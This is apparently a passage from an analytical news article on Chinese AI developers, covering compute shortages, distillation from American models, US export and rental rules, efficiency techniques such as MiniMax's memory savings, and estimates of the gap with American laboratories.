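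Distillation could therefore explain part of ByteDance's lag as well as the start-ups' success. How much it matters should become clearer now that American companies have made it harder. According to 李, Anthropic said in October that unauthorized users were getting 90 to 99 percent less data from Claude, although the company can measure only what it detects. The data supplier 李 interviewed thought such restrictions hurt Chinese developers more than the chip shortage did.

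The US rule on renting compute followed within weeks, so a developer that falls behind in 2027 may have lost access to both chips and training data, and it will be hard to tell which loss mattered more. Comparing firms could partly separate the two effects. If ByteDance does not distill, as it says, the rule should hurt it but the restrictions on distillation should not. The reverse would be true of a firm that distilled heavily but trained on chips in China.

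Large amounts of compute do not guarantee a leading model. ByteDance had more compute than its rivals and still fell behind in early 2026. Its late attention to coding probably contributed, if 陈 and 高 are right that the large firms missed how important coding had become. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's results came from efficiency and how much from distillation or uncounted rented chips.

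### The gap with American laboratories

Chinese executives have long described chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects compute to stay scarce for two more years. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau expects US restrictions to slow AI development but thinks Chinese suppliers will catch up.

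The gap in computing power is large even for individual researchers. Huxiu reports that Lambert told a Moonshot researcher, half-jokingly, that an ordinary colleague at OpenAI might have several thousand H100-equivalents. That is several times the peak allocation of the best-supplied Chinese researcher Li interviewed. An industry source told the 21st Century Business Herald that foreign developers could now produce a new model every two or three months, while Chinese developers had needed six months in 2025. But Tencent released major versions of its model about every two months in 2026, so not every Chinese firm is slower.

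Other people in the industry think scarcity has forced Chinese firms to make useful improvements. Zhou Zhengang of the research firm IDC said the restrictions cut off a cheap and mature source of technology but push the whole supply chain to invest in chips and interconnect. Huang Shan, a manager at the computer maker Lenovo, expects Chinese chips to rival the H200 in 2027. Lenovo's infrastructure business could profit if they do, and Huawei doesn't plan to have a chip more powerful than the H200 until the very end of that year.

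To cope with limited compute and high-bandwidth memory, MiniMax, for example, cut the record that its M4 model keeps of each token to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of these records to ordinary storage drives. MiniMax reports that each system can now process prompts 4.48 times as fast and generate answers eight times as fast, according to Yicai.

Efficient models may also have narrowed the gap. After K3's release in July, Lambert estimated that Chinese models were three to five months behind American ones, down from six to nine. His estimate predates the restrictions on distillation and the November rule. It also covers only released models. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, warned in January that American companies had stronger unreleased models, so the gap might not have narrowed.

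According to 张, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that tighter controls on chips, remote access and distillation could widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would benefit from such controls. But his argument holds even if Chinese engineers are as efficient as American ones, because the side with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments.

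Chinese firms' plans suggest they see efficiency as an addition to compute, not a replacement for it. Zhu thinks small models do well on everyday tasks but reach a limit on rare ones. ByteDance is discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as K3. Tencent has decided to cut some loss-making businesses to free up money for chips in 2027, a person close to the company told the 21st Century Business Herald.
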